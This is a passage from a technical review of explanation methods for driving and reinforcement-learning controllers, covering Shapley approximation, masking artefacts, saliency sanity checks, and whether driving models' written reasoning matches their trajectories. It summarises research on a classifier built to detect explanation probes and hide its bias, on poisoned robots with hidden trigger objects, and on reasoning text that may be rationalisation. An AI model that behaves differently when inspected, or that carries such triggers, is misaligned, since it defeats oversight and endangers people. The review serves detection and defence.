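Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a value for every set of inputs in every state, and when explaining outcomes, finding each of these values is a separate reinforcement learning problem. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train networks to estimate these values. One network learns the controller's average behaviour for any set of known inputs. For outcomes, another learns the future reward for any combination of state and missing inputs. A final network learns to output the Shapley values directly, using the same weighted regression as Kernel SHAP, so each new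 explanation takes only one pass through that network.

They tested the method on Mastermind, a code-breaking game. In a version with 53 states and eight inputs, where they could calculate the exact values, the mean squared error of every network was below 0.01, although errors built up from one network to the next. In a version with 36 inputs and more than 280 billion states, training took about as many updates as in versions with 24 and 30 inputs, but they could not calculate the exact values, so nobody knows how accurate those explanations are. One of these explanations, which is plausible for a good player, assigned almost no credit for the next guess to the first guess and most of it to guesses two to four, which together contained all the information in the first.

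Beechey and Şimşek also skip the network for average behaviour. They train the final network on single randomly chosen states that match the known inputs, and the differences average out. This halved the training time and removed one source of error.

If the controller is still learning, its explanations go out of date. When the explanation networks received only one or two updates per controller update, their errors jumped whenever the controller's behaviour changed quickly. With ten or more updates, the errors stayed fairly low.

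The experiments cover only controllers that choose from a short list of actions. Beechey and Şimşek expect the method to extend easily to continuous actions such as steering angles. They consider continuous states a bigger obstacle, because a car almost never returns to exactly the same speed and position, so its logs contain few examples of its actions in situations that match the known inputs.

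## How far can these explanations be trusted?

Most of the methods described so far run the controller on altered inputs, and the alteration itself can change the action, as with the grey patch on the crossing.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

Training shapes a network's output on inputs that resemble the training data, but on very different inputs the output can be almost anything. The altered inputs that LIME creates can differ greatly from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) made altered copies of 6,172 criminal defendants' records the way LIME does, then plotted the copies and the originals in two dimensions. Even in this crude picture, the altered records were spread out very differently from the real ones.

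One remedy is to retrain the network. Researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, train a new network on what is left, and measure how much worse it performs. The new network has seen grey patches during training, so a drop in accuracy reflects lost information. This requires a full training run for each method tested, and the result describes the new network rather than the original. If pedestrians and red lights usually appear together, a network retrained without pedestrians can learn to use the lights, and pedestrians would score as unimportant even if the original network relied on them. Li and colleagues trained their stop-or-go network with random objects missing, a variant that requires less computation.

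The other remedy is to fill the gap with realistic background. In *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), the researchers checked their edits by running a separate object detector on the images after removing a pedestrian. The detector found the pedestrian in all of the original images but in only 8.5% of the edited ones. As a control, they changed the lighting of the whole image, and the detector still found the pedestrian 89.9% of the time. A planner that uses the pedestrian and ignores the lighting should change its plan much more after the removal than after the relighting.

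The detector check shows that the pedestrian is gone, but not that the planner processes the filled-in area as it would an ordinary street. For a lidar-based planner, the researchers delete the points inside the pedestrian's box, which leaves a gap where the laser would have hit the road behind her. Schinagl and colleagues found signs that a detector can use such gaps to detect objects.

Masking causes a further problem when researchers also use it to grade explanations. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026), another version of Yang and colleagues' study, scores every method by insertion and deletion with the same image regions and masking operation. This favours methods that search for high scores, and it hides any effect of the mask itself because the search and the test use the same mask.

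*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of this circularity. The study looked for objects that a planner reacts to but shouldn't. One of the methods it compared deletes every object that a geometric formula rates as unable to affect the car. An obvious test is to delete all the low-rated objects and check whether the plan still changes. The method scored a perfect 1.00 on every planner because it had already deleted those objects, so the test had nothing left to remove.

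Guo and colleagues therefore inserted a new irrelevant object instead and checked whether the plan changed. The method still scored 0.993, but it did so by deleting 67% of all objects, most of which the planner had never relied on. Their own method deleted 13%, and its score fell from 0.983 in the circular test to 0.969 in the new one. For a planner that relied more heavily on irrelevant objects, the circular test inflated the score by 0.064.

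### Maps that survive random weights

A heat map can look convincing just because it outlines the objects in the picture. An edge detector, a filter that draws outlines, does this without using the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some explanation methods produce images strikingly similar to an edge detector's, and they devised two tests to identify such methods.

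The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the image, and compares the new maps with the original. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the learned behaviour should change. The second test trains another network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network has learned no real connection between images and labels, so its maps should also differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

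| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation (a gradient with negative values set to zero at each ReLU) | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation) | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient multiplied by input | Mixed |

The mixed results depend on how one compares the maps. Both of these methods multiply by the input, so the outline of a bird stays visible even after several blocks of layers have random weights. But the signs of the scores change, which a map of absolute values would not show. When the comparison includes signs, the rank correlation with the original map falls to zero almost as soon as the top layers are random.

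*TuringPAI* (2026) uses integrated gradients to compare two versions of a driving VLA's image encoder. It reports, as a qualitative observation, that both versions' maps highlight broadly similar objects and that the newer version's maps tend to be more concentrated on key objects. Given Adebayo and colleagues' results, similar maps are weak evidence that two networks use the same cues, because the maps may look alike even when the weights have little in common. VisualBackProp would fail the first stage of the weight test because it ignores the last three layers of NVIDIA's steering network.

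Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute how much the tests prove, arguing that the choice of images influenced the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it even if the method is sound.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which only part of each image determines the correct label. In one, they added shapes to images of digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps for the trained network differed visibly from those for a random network. The plain gradient did equally well. They judged the maps mainly by eye,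 but their examples are enough to show that guided backpropagation's maps sometimes depend on what a network has learned.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the weight test to rank methods. They prove that maps of pure noise get nearly the best possible score, because two noise maps never resemble each other. They also point out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake in the background, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after the randomisation. In tests that hid parts of the image, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, whereas the weight test ranked the plain gradient higher.

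Passing the weight test is therefore little evidence for a method, but a map that can't change when the steering layers change still explains the steering poorly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors (2023)* applies both tests to object detectors, which are closer to what a car uses.

### Stories about Atari agents

A heat map shows which parts of its input a controller is sensitive to, and people then infer why. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied how researchers do this for agents trained by reinforcement learning. They collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that were based on heat maps, all from 11 papers in a set of 90. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also suggested what it had learned. Only three claims came with further evidence. One was supported by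 more heat maps from other runs, and the other two by changing something in the picture to see how the agent responded. Some claims were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in a form that an experiment can refute. Each claim should say which things are bright on the heat map, what the agent has learned about them, and how that makes it act. They tested three claims of their own in Toybox, a version of some Atari games that lets researchers edit the state of the game. The game draws the picture from the edited state, so there are no grey patches. For each case they made three kinds of heat map, using gradients, blurring and the masking of whole objects.

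The first claim concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to a popular story, agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks, and the heat map is bright around the tunnel. If the story is right, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the bricks are shifted sideways. But the brightness faded when the tunnel moved left and increased when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern. Because the brightness depended on the tunnel's location, the map was not evidence of a general skill at aiming for tunnels. Atrey and colleagues measured the brightness but not where the agent sent the ball, so this agent may still have aimed at tunnels in some places.

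The second claim came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, showing random numbers, freezing it, and counting down from 3,000. The agent played worse, often dying early, and how much worse depended on the change. Yet the score stayed about as bright as before. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27, and only one value was statistically significant. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how the agent used it or how much a change would hurt its play.

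The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become brighter as they approach the player. Atrey and colleagues write that 1,000 frames of ordinary play showed no correlation between brightness and distance, but in their figures one of the five enemies was brighter when it was close (a correlation of −0.28 with distance) and another was slightly brighter when it was far away (0.12). When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were all between −0.06 and 0.04, and none was significant. Someone who had watched only the first of these enemies during ordinary play would have seen a real correlation and wrongly concluded that approaching the player made the enemy brighter.

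These results come from two simple games and one type of agent, so they don't show how often explanations of driving networks are wrong. But they support Atrey and colleagues' advice to use heat maps for finding hypotheses and experiments for testing them. If a map highlights a pedestrian and an engineer concludes that the car yields to people about to cross, the engineer can move the pedestrian back from the kerb in a simulator and see whether the car still slows down.

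### Different methods, different runs

Two methods can explain the same action differently, even when they start from the same numbers. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez scored objects using PlanT 2.0's attention weights in three ways. They summed the weights, used the last layer alone, and multiplied the layers' weights together, a method called rollout. The sum found the largest share of relevant objects. Rollout produced fewer false alarms than the sum because it favours objects that receive attention in many layers. The last layer alone did worst on both measures. Only the deletion test could show which score was closer to the truth.

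The choice of attribution method can also affect which warning signs engineers look for. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* reports that when the researchers replaced their own attribution maps for the planner GenAD with RISE maps, the best warning sign of a bad plan changed from how widely attribution spreads within each image to how unequally it is divided among the cameras. The direction of each measure's relationship with risk stayed the same, which is somewhat reassuring.

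Some disagreements are legitimate: in the example of the robot's detour around a bin and a box, 0.1 metres and 0.25 metres were correct answers to different questions. Other disagreements come from chance, because LIME, RISE and sampled Shapley values use random samples. Halving the random error in an average takes about four times as many samples. If the controller has a random component, as Alpamayo does, the ranking of objects can also change from run to run. Repeating the explanation with new random seeds shows how much of it is stable.

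Another kind of instability appears when engineers retrain the network, and more samples won't fix it. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be at once faithful to the network, stable under retraining and complete (ranking every input). The core of the proof is short and computer-checked. If two inputs carry much the same information, two training runs can produce equally good networks, one relying mostly on the first input and the other mostly on the second. Faithful rankings for the two networks must then put these inputs in opposite orders. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability.

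The theorem concerns importance averaged over many cases, but the same thing could happen with a single action. For the robot arm that moves a lever, the action might be correctly attributed to the distance to the lever before a software update and to the joint angles afterwards. Averaging over at least 25 retrained networks reduces the share of flipped rankings to below 1%, but equivalent inputs are then reported as tied. The average is also of little use to an investigator, because only one of the networks controlled the robot.

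### Hiding a cause on purpose

Because altered inputs are easy to recognise, a dishonest developer can make a controller behave well on them. Slack and colleagues showed how to do this with classifiers. They started with a classifier f that used only a person's race or gender, and a harmless one, ψ, that ignored both. They then trained a third program to distinguish real records from the altered ones that LIME and SHAP generate. The disguised classifier e uses this program to decide which of the other two should answer:

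$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data}\\ \psi(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks altered}\end{cases}$$

Slack and colleagues built a classifier that makes biased decisions about real people but switches to a harmless classifier for most of the inputs that LIME and SHAP generate to probe it. They tested it on data about criminal defendants, crime in communities and loan applicants. They report that the explanations did not flag race or gender as important for any of the test cases.

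A driving network could be disguised in the same way. It might ignore cyclists in ordinary images but respond to them properly whenever part of the image is grey. This attack requires a developer who wants to deceive, but a network built without that intent may also behave differently on altered images, and the explanation would be just as wrong. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence for LIME and SHAP. A more general defence is to make the test inputs hard to tell from real ones. If an inspector removes a cyclist from a simulated scene or a test track, the sensors record an ordinary street, with nothing to mark it as a test.

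### What a score can't settle

Some questions can't be answered from SHAP or integrated gradients scores alone, even if the developer is honest and there is no random error. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for all methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the whole difference between the model's output and its baseline output, which is the efficiency property of Shapley values. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.

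The problem can arise even with a single input. Suppose two controllers brake according to a detector's confidence that a pedestrian is present, which is now 0.8, compared with a baseline of 0.

- Controller A brakes at 5 m/s² times the confidence, which gives 4 m/s².
- Controller B's braking rises twice as steeply, to 6 m/s² at a confidence of 0.6, then falls at the same rate, which also gives 4 m/s² at 0.8.

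Neither controller brakes at the baseline, so any complete method gives the confidence a score of 4 for both. But if the detector's confidence rose slightly, A would brake harder and B would brake less. The score doesn't show this difference because it measures the total change in braking from the baseline, not the effect of small changes in confidence near 0.8.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two behaviours near the current input. They describe a user who tries to tell from the score which of the two behaviours a model has. The user's specificity is the guaranteed chance of recognising the first behaviour, and the sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognising the second. The theorem says that

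$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than flipping a coin.

The proof assumes that the inputs can vary continuously around the current value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the model comes from a class flexible enough to bend freely outside that neighbourhood, as ordinary neural networks can. A linear model can't, so its scores are reliable. The proof covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often the scores are unreliable for real networks.

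Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the explanation methods' scores to guess whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. However, the image tests covered single pixels, which matter less to an engineer working on self-driving vehicles than whole pedestrians do.

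The theorem leaves two options open. For a sufficiently small change, the plain gradient answers the question about sensitivity perfectly. For larger changes, the user can simply run the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of input, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε within a range δ. With n random trials, Bilodeau and colleagues' test never raises a false alarm and has a sensitivity of

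$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^{n}$$

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. If several inputs may change together, the number of runs rises to roughly 20,000 for ten inputs.

Many questions about a robot or car take much less computation to answer. Finding out whether the car would have braked without the pedestrian takes one run of the planner, or a few if the planner is random. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then testing it directly, as the deletion experiments do. If sampling isn't enough, a formal proof can cover every value in a range, though so far only for small networks.

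### Planting a cause

Nobody usually knows the true explanation for a controller's action, so researchers can't check a method's explanation against it. They can instead build a controller whose actions have a known cause and test whether the method finds that cause. Yona and Greenfeld did a similar test with digits and shapes.

Guo and colleagues did this for driving by generating 400 simple scenes and writing a mock planner that brakes for real hazards, such as a vehicle cutting in. They also programmed two faults into the planner, making it brake for mailboxes in any weather and for billboards only in sunshine. Then they removed each object in turn and measured how much the plan changed, scaling the results so that the most influential object in each scene scored 1.

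| Object | Average influence | Should it matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | 0.84 | No, planted |
| Vehicle ahead or cutting in | 0.76 | Yes |
| Pedestrian | 0.74 | Yes |
| Billboard | 0.25 | No, planted (sunshine only) |
| Tree | 0.01 | No |

Removal found 92% of the planted cases, but only 34% of the objects it flagged were planted. Guo and colleagues count this as a failure because they wanted a list of faulty behaviors. Judged on fidelity, though, the result is good, because most of the supposed false alarms were real hazards that the planner did brake for, and the trees, which had no effect, scored almost zero.

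To separate bad habits from good ones, they combined the influence of each object with a geometric estimate ρ of whether it could affect the car, based on its position, speed and type. Leaving aside a term for differences between environments, the score is

$$\text{influence}\times(1-\rho)$$

and objects with a high ρ are never flagged. This found 89% of the planted cases, and 95% of the flagged objects were planted. The test suits the method well, because the planted objects usually stood beside the road, where ρ is low. A planner that braked too hard for blue cars in its own lane would escape detection. The mock planner is also a set of written rules, so deleting an object can't confuse it the way a grey patch might confuse a trained network.

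Guo and colleagues also examined SparseDrive, a trained planner, on 81 frames of real driving. On average, objects that could plausibly affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence on its plan as those that couldn't. But in individual frames, the most influential object that couldn't plausibly affect the car changed the plan as much as a real hazard did. Nobody planted these causes, so there is no way to check whether each one is a flaw the planner learned or a reaction to the object's deletion.

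Security research offers a harder test of explanations, using trained networks. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) addresses attacks in which poisoned training examples make a robot act unsafely when it sees a harmless-looking object. Its defence looks for parts of the image that receive abnormal attention and erases them while the robot is running. Because the object is a known cause of the unsafe action, the same poisoned robots could be used to test whether LIME, RISE or integrated gradients identify it.

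Explanation methods can also be checked against cases where an object is known to have no influence. *Pictura* (2026) tests a driving policy that sees only camera images by gradually hiding another road user behind an obstacle. The road user's effect on speed and braking shrinks and reaches zero once it is fully hidden, as it must, since the policy can no longer see it. A second policy, which receives the positions of all road users directly, still reacts. An explanation method that attributed the first policy's braking to a fully hidden cyclist would be wrong.

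### What to state with an explanation

An explanation is easier to check if it comes with details of how it was produced, including the baseline value that replaced the original input. "The pedestrian caused the braking" could mean that the car drove on after someone replaced her with grey pixels, painted road over her, or deleted her from the object list. For an edited image, it also helps to report whether a separate detector could still find her.

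The choice of which output to explain matters just as much. *Immersive Explainability* (2025) uses gradients to explain a mobile robot's forward speed. It leaves out turning speed because the two together would be hard to show to users, so its maps can't explain a turn.

Engineers can measure the noise in the planned speed by rerunning the unedited scene with new random seeds or a reordered object list. Suppose 99% of these reruns differ by less than 0.6 metres per second. If painting out the pedestrian raises the planned speed from 3 to 8 metres per second, the effect is well above the noise, whereas an increase of 0.4 would be within it.

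If the explanation comes from a surrogate model, the report should give the surrogate's error near the situation being explained, in the same units as the action. A surrogate that is typically off by 1 metre per second can't explain why a car slowed by half a metre per second, even if its weights look clear.

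## Does a driving model's written reasoning explain its trajectory?

A driving VLA writes a reason before each plan, so an outsider gets an explanation without altering any input. The text can reach the trajectory in different ways. AutoVLA writes out its reasoning, then continues the same sequence with tokens that stand for short movements. Alpamayo writes a single sentence, and its trajectory expert uses the language model's internal states. ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene, but its planner receives only a condensed planning token, not the text.

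Developers like written reasoning because people can read it. Tang, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 130 methods for NVIDIA in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026). They point out that engineers can compare the text with traffic rules, correct it with labelled examples and show it to passengers. They also warn that the text may be a rationalisation, because a separate part of the network may have produced the action.

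Written reasoning can affect a car's trajectory even if it gives the wrong cause for the car's action. For example, a model might mistake a post for a pedestrian and brake because of what it wrote. If a real pedestrian in the image triggers the braking directly, the text can give the right cause but have no effect on the trajectory. Researchers test whether the text affects the trajectory by editing the text and keeping the images the same. They test whether it gives the real cause by editing the images.

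### Editing the text

This kind of test comes from research on language models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), the researchers altered a model's reasoning, for example by adding mistakes, and observed its behaviour on multiple-choice questions. In October 2026, Manalu and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, applied it to trajectories. Because mere rewording can shift a trajectory slightly, they also had a language model paraphrase each reason, and subtracted the paraphrase's effect from the effect of each edit T:

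$$\Delta_T=D(a_T,a_{\text{self}})-D(a_{\text{paraphrase}},a_{\text{self}})$$

Here a_self is the trajectory the model plans from its own text, and D is the ADE or FDE. The table gives the average Δ in ADE as a share of the change from blanking the cameras. DriveLM contains 799 nuScenes scenes, and PhysicalAI-AV contains 349 real driving events from NVIDIA.

| Edit | AutoVLA, DriveLM | ORION, DriveLM | AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV |
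|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 19% | 7% | 26% | 7% | 0% |
| Replace it with dots and line breaks | 17% | 8% | 17% | 1% | 3% |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% | 14% |
| Rewrite the decision, such as left to right | 8% | −1% | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Negate the decision with a fixed template | 1% | 4% | 1% | 3% | 18% |

AutoVLA's and ORION's trajectories changed more when the reasoning text was blanked than when its meaning was altered. Their planners seem to need some text where the reasoning usually goes, but its content matters much less. Alpamayo-R1's trajectories changed clearly for only one of the three alterations in meaning. The trajectories of Alpamayo-1.5, a later version, changed for all three, by 14% to 19% as much as when the text was blanked.

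Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning sentence, however, changed its planned path no more than paraphrasing the sentence did. The sentence probably repeats information the model already gets from the images. Replacing it with a different reason can still change the path.

Blank cameras are an extreme and unnatural input, so the 19% doesn't measure the text's share of the responsibility for the plan. Rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's plan 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did on average, and 2.1 metres more at the end point. That could be most of the change from a small nudge left to a small nudge right, but it would be very little of the change from driving on to stopping. Dividing each change by the change the new decision calls for would help.

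### Left, right and the bend in the road

Manalu and colleagues also compared text and trajectory without editing either. When the text described a move to the left or right, they checked whether the trajectory ended on that side. AutoVLA's trajectory matched the text in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance.

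Road curvature could explain much of the Alpamayo result. The test uses the sideways position of the trajectory's end point, so a car that moves left within its lane can still end up to the right of its initial heading if the lane bends right. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes such a case. Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning was to nudge left because a trash bin was sticking out into its lane, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. Relative to the lane, the car did move left, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. If bends are larger than nudges and unrelated to them, the end-point test will show about 50% agreement even for a model whose trajectories always match its reasoning.

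Yu and colleagues had people compare 100 of Alpamayo-1.5's written reasons with its trajectories, and 74 were judged consistent. This is probably a better estimate than the left-right test of how often the model does what it writes. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Yu and colleagues' sample includes decisions such as stopping or keeping a distance and leaves out reasons that the annotators had already rejected as unreliable. Repeating the left-right test with positions measured from the lane centre would show how much of the mismatch is real.

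AutoVLA's high score has a different weakness. The model also receives driving instructions, so an instruction to turn left can produce both a sentence about turning left and a left turn, without either depending on the other. This would explain why AutoVLA's text and trajectory agree so often even though changing the text's meaning has little effect on the trajectory.

ORION shows the same pattern more strongly. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber tested it in the CARLA simulator for *VLADriveBench* (2026). ORION's text and action agreed on whether to speed up, hold speed or slow down in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation, and did so more consistently than Alpamayo's. The researchers then took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. This reduced the distance ORION planned to travel over the next three seconds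 by an average of 0.437 metres. Shuffling the words into nonsense reduced it by 0.429 metres, and replacing the text with the word "depicts" repeated over and over reduced it by 0.846 metres. The text therefore affects ORION's plan, but not through its meaning.

### Three answers about one model

Published experiments that edit the reasoning text give conflicting results for Alpamayo-1.5. *CausalDriveBench* tested driving VLAs with five contradictory reasons. OpenREAD planned nearly the same trajectory for all five as long as it had its camera images. Its trajectories spread out somewhat when the images were masked, and clearly when its motion history was masked too. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectories stayed close together even with both masked.

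Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite in CARLA. On an empty road, a sentence about a pedestrian shortened the distance Alpamayo-1.5 planned to travel in two seconds by 0.35 metres, one about a car shortened it by 0.39, and one about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08. In closed loop these effects added up, and after 5.9 seconds of sentences about a car ahead, the vehicle was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. On another route, the model kept getting stuck while generating text about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. It failed to finish the route in four attempts, but finished every time when the researchers replaced its text with a reason to accelerate.

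Differences in test conditions probably account for much of the disagreement between the three results. The *CausalDriveBench* experiment covers a single scene, a car accelerating through a green light at an open junction, and its null result could also come from a fault in how the text was inserted. Alpamayo was trained on real camera images, so CARLA's graphics are unfamiliar to it. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this weakens the influence of the images, and they treat their effect sizes as upper limits. The KAIST result falls between the other two and is the best estimate because it averages over hundreds of real events in the model's usual input format.

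A fourth study, *Lost in Fog* (2026), disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs in eight ways and compared the plans before and after. The plan moved by 21.8 metres on average when the written reason changed and by 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. This difference doesn't show that the reason shapes the plan, because a severe disturbance can change each separately, as the driving instruction can for AutoVLA. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) also cites work in which small changes to the images altered Alpamayo-R1's actions, in some cases enough to cause collisions, while its reasons stayed the same.

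### Does the text name the real cause?

A written reason can't correctly explain a trajectory if the cause it gives isn't in the scene. Yu and colleagues checked 150 of Alpamayo-1.5's reasons against the scene and found 50 unreliable. Of these, 43 contained a claim that the images didn't support, such as a lead vehicle that was actually in the next lane. Reasons for keeping to the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so the model's error rate in ordinary driving may differ.

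Manalu and colleagues removed the object that each reason named. They painted it out of every camera view and frame in which it appeared, along with its shadow and reflections, and excluded edits that left visible traces. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. They then had each model generate a new reason and trajectory.

The new reasons never implied that the missing object was still there, so the text does follow the images. But the trajectories didn't always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its planned path stayed about the same. Road curvature can't explain this mismatch, because both paths are on the same road.

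The model's written reasoning stops mentioning the truck once the truck disappears, but this doesn't show that the truck had influenced the original plan. To show that, the plan would have to change more when the named object disappears than when an unnamed object of similar size and distance does. The study doesn't make this comparison.

*CausalDriveBench* also tests a model's understanding, using 7,285 questions about causes. The questions distinguish between things that affect the car now (a green light), things that could affect it within half a second (a pedestrian beside the crossing) and things that are merely visible (a parked car). The best of 13 models, the general vision-language model Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% correctly, where guessing would give 45.8%. Alpamayo-1.5, which builds on a model from the same family, scored 36.9%. Some of the gap may be due to format, since answers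 that the scoring program couldn't read counted as wrong.

In the benchmark, models must also plan for a changed scene, such as the same junction with a red light. ORION's plan stayed practically the same in 98.7% of these cases and Alpamayo-1.5's in 34%. Alpamayo-1.5 made a meaningful change in the right direction in 16.8%. Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with trajectory error (−0.1). A model that answers causal questions well is therefore not necessarily a good planner, but comparing models can't show whether text and plan are connected inside any one of them.

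### Letting checked facts into a planner

Another approach keeps the text outside the planner and controls how it enters. In November 2026, Jain and colleagues used Drive-JEPA, an end-to-end planner that proposes 32 paths and picks one, and left its weights unchanged. A separate vision-language model wrote a fact sheet for each scene, which included the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the stop line, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the free distance.

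They tried two ways of using the sheet. In the first, learned components took the facts as extra input and used them to either re-rank or generate the paths. In the second, fixed rules removed any path that contradicted the facts, for example by crossing the stop line at a red light. The score below combines safety, progress and comfort on a set of difficult scenes, and the unchanged planner gets 41.2.

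| How the facts were used | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Input to a learned re-ranker | 35.5 | 36.7 without the facts |
| Input to a retrained path generator | 39.4 | 40.8 without the facts |
| Rules, with the model's facts | 43.6 | 2.0 above the matched control (−0.1 to 4.2) |
| Rules, with exact facts from maps and annotations | 45.6 | 3.6 above the matched control (1.7 to 5.6) |

The matched control switches to the planner's next-best path in the same frames without consulting any facts. It accounts for the possibility that changing a bad plan helps whatever the reason for the change. The margin over this control could be due to chance with the model's own facts, but it is clearly above zero with exact facts (brackets give 95% intervals), so accurate facts seem to help.

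The re-ranker depended on the written facts, since removing them changed its choice in more than a third of frames, but they didn't improve its score. It was also impossible to tell which fact had changed a given choice. With the rules, each removed path comes with the fact it contradicted, and this explanation has perfect fidelity because the program applied that rule. The fact itself can still be wrong, and the simulator confirmed it in only 40% of the 1,221 frames where the rules changed the plan. The rules also explain only why a path was removed, not why Drive-JEPA had preferred it.

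### Rewarding reasons that match the action

Developers can also train a model so that its reasoning matches its actions. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, first examined whether the two match without special effort. They compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples and found that the trajectories often improved while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

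They then trained a planner that writes a scene description, a justification and a short decision such as "yield", followed by the trajectory. A second model, a critic called Pinocchio, judges five links in this chain: images to description, description to justification, justification to decision, decision to trajectory, and justification directly to trajectory. If c(u,v) is the critic's probability that step v is consistent with step u, and a* is the human driver's trajectory, training maximises

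$$-\mathrm{ADE}(a,a^{*})+\sum_{(u,v)}\lambda_{u,v}\log c(u,v)$$

The logarithm is zero when the critic's confidence that a link holds is 1 and falls steeply as that confidence drops, so one bad link greatly lowers the planner's score.

The critic learned from labels by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's general-purpose model. On a sample of 100 reasoning traces, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. After training on about 100,000 American driving scenarios, the planners drove on roughly 20,000 recorded scenarios from Germany:

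| Training | ADE | All five links consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for accurate trajectories | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reward from a model that compares the reasoning with an expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Pinocchio gave the most consistent reasoning, but its average displacement error (ADE) was about 4% higher than that of the planner trained for accuracy. Its advantage in consistency came from the two links that end in the trajectory. On the links that begin with the images and the description, comparison with an expert's reasoning worked better.

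In a second test, Foutter and colleagues painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The Pinocchio planner recognised the hazard, reacted properly and cited it as the reason in its written reasoning in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. Both rates are very low, and the difference is about two scenes.

Gemini labelled the critic's training data and also judged the results, so the planner may have learned partly to match Gemini's judgments. Foutter and colleagues also acknowledge the deeper limit that consistency is necessary for faithful reasoning but doesn't guarantee it, because the planner could choose its action by another route and write text to match. AutoVLA and ORION already show that agreement between the text and the action is different from the text's influence on the action. Running the KAIST edits on the Pinocchio planner would show whether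 its text influences its actions.

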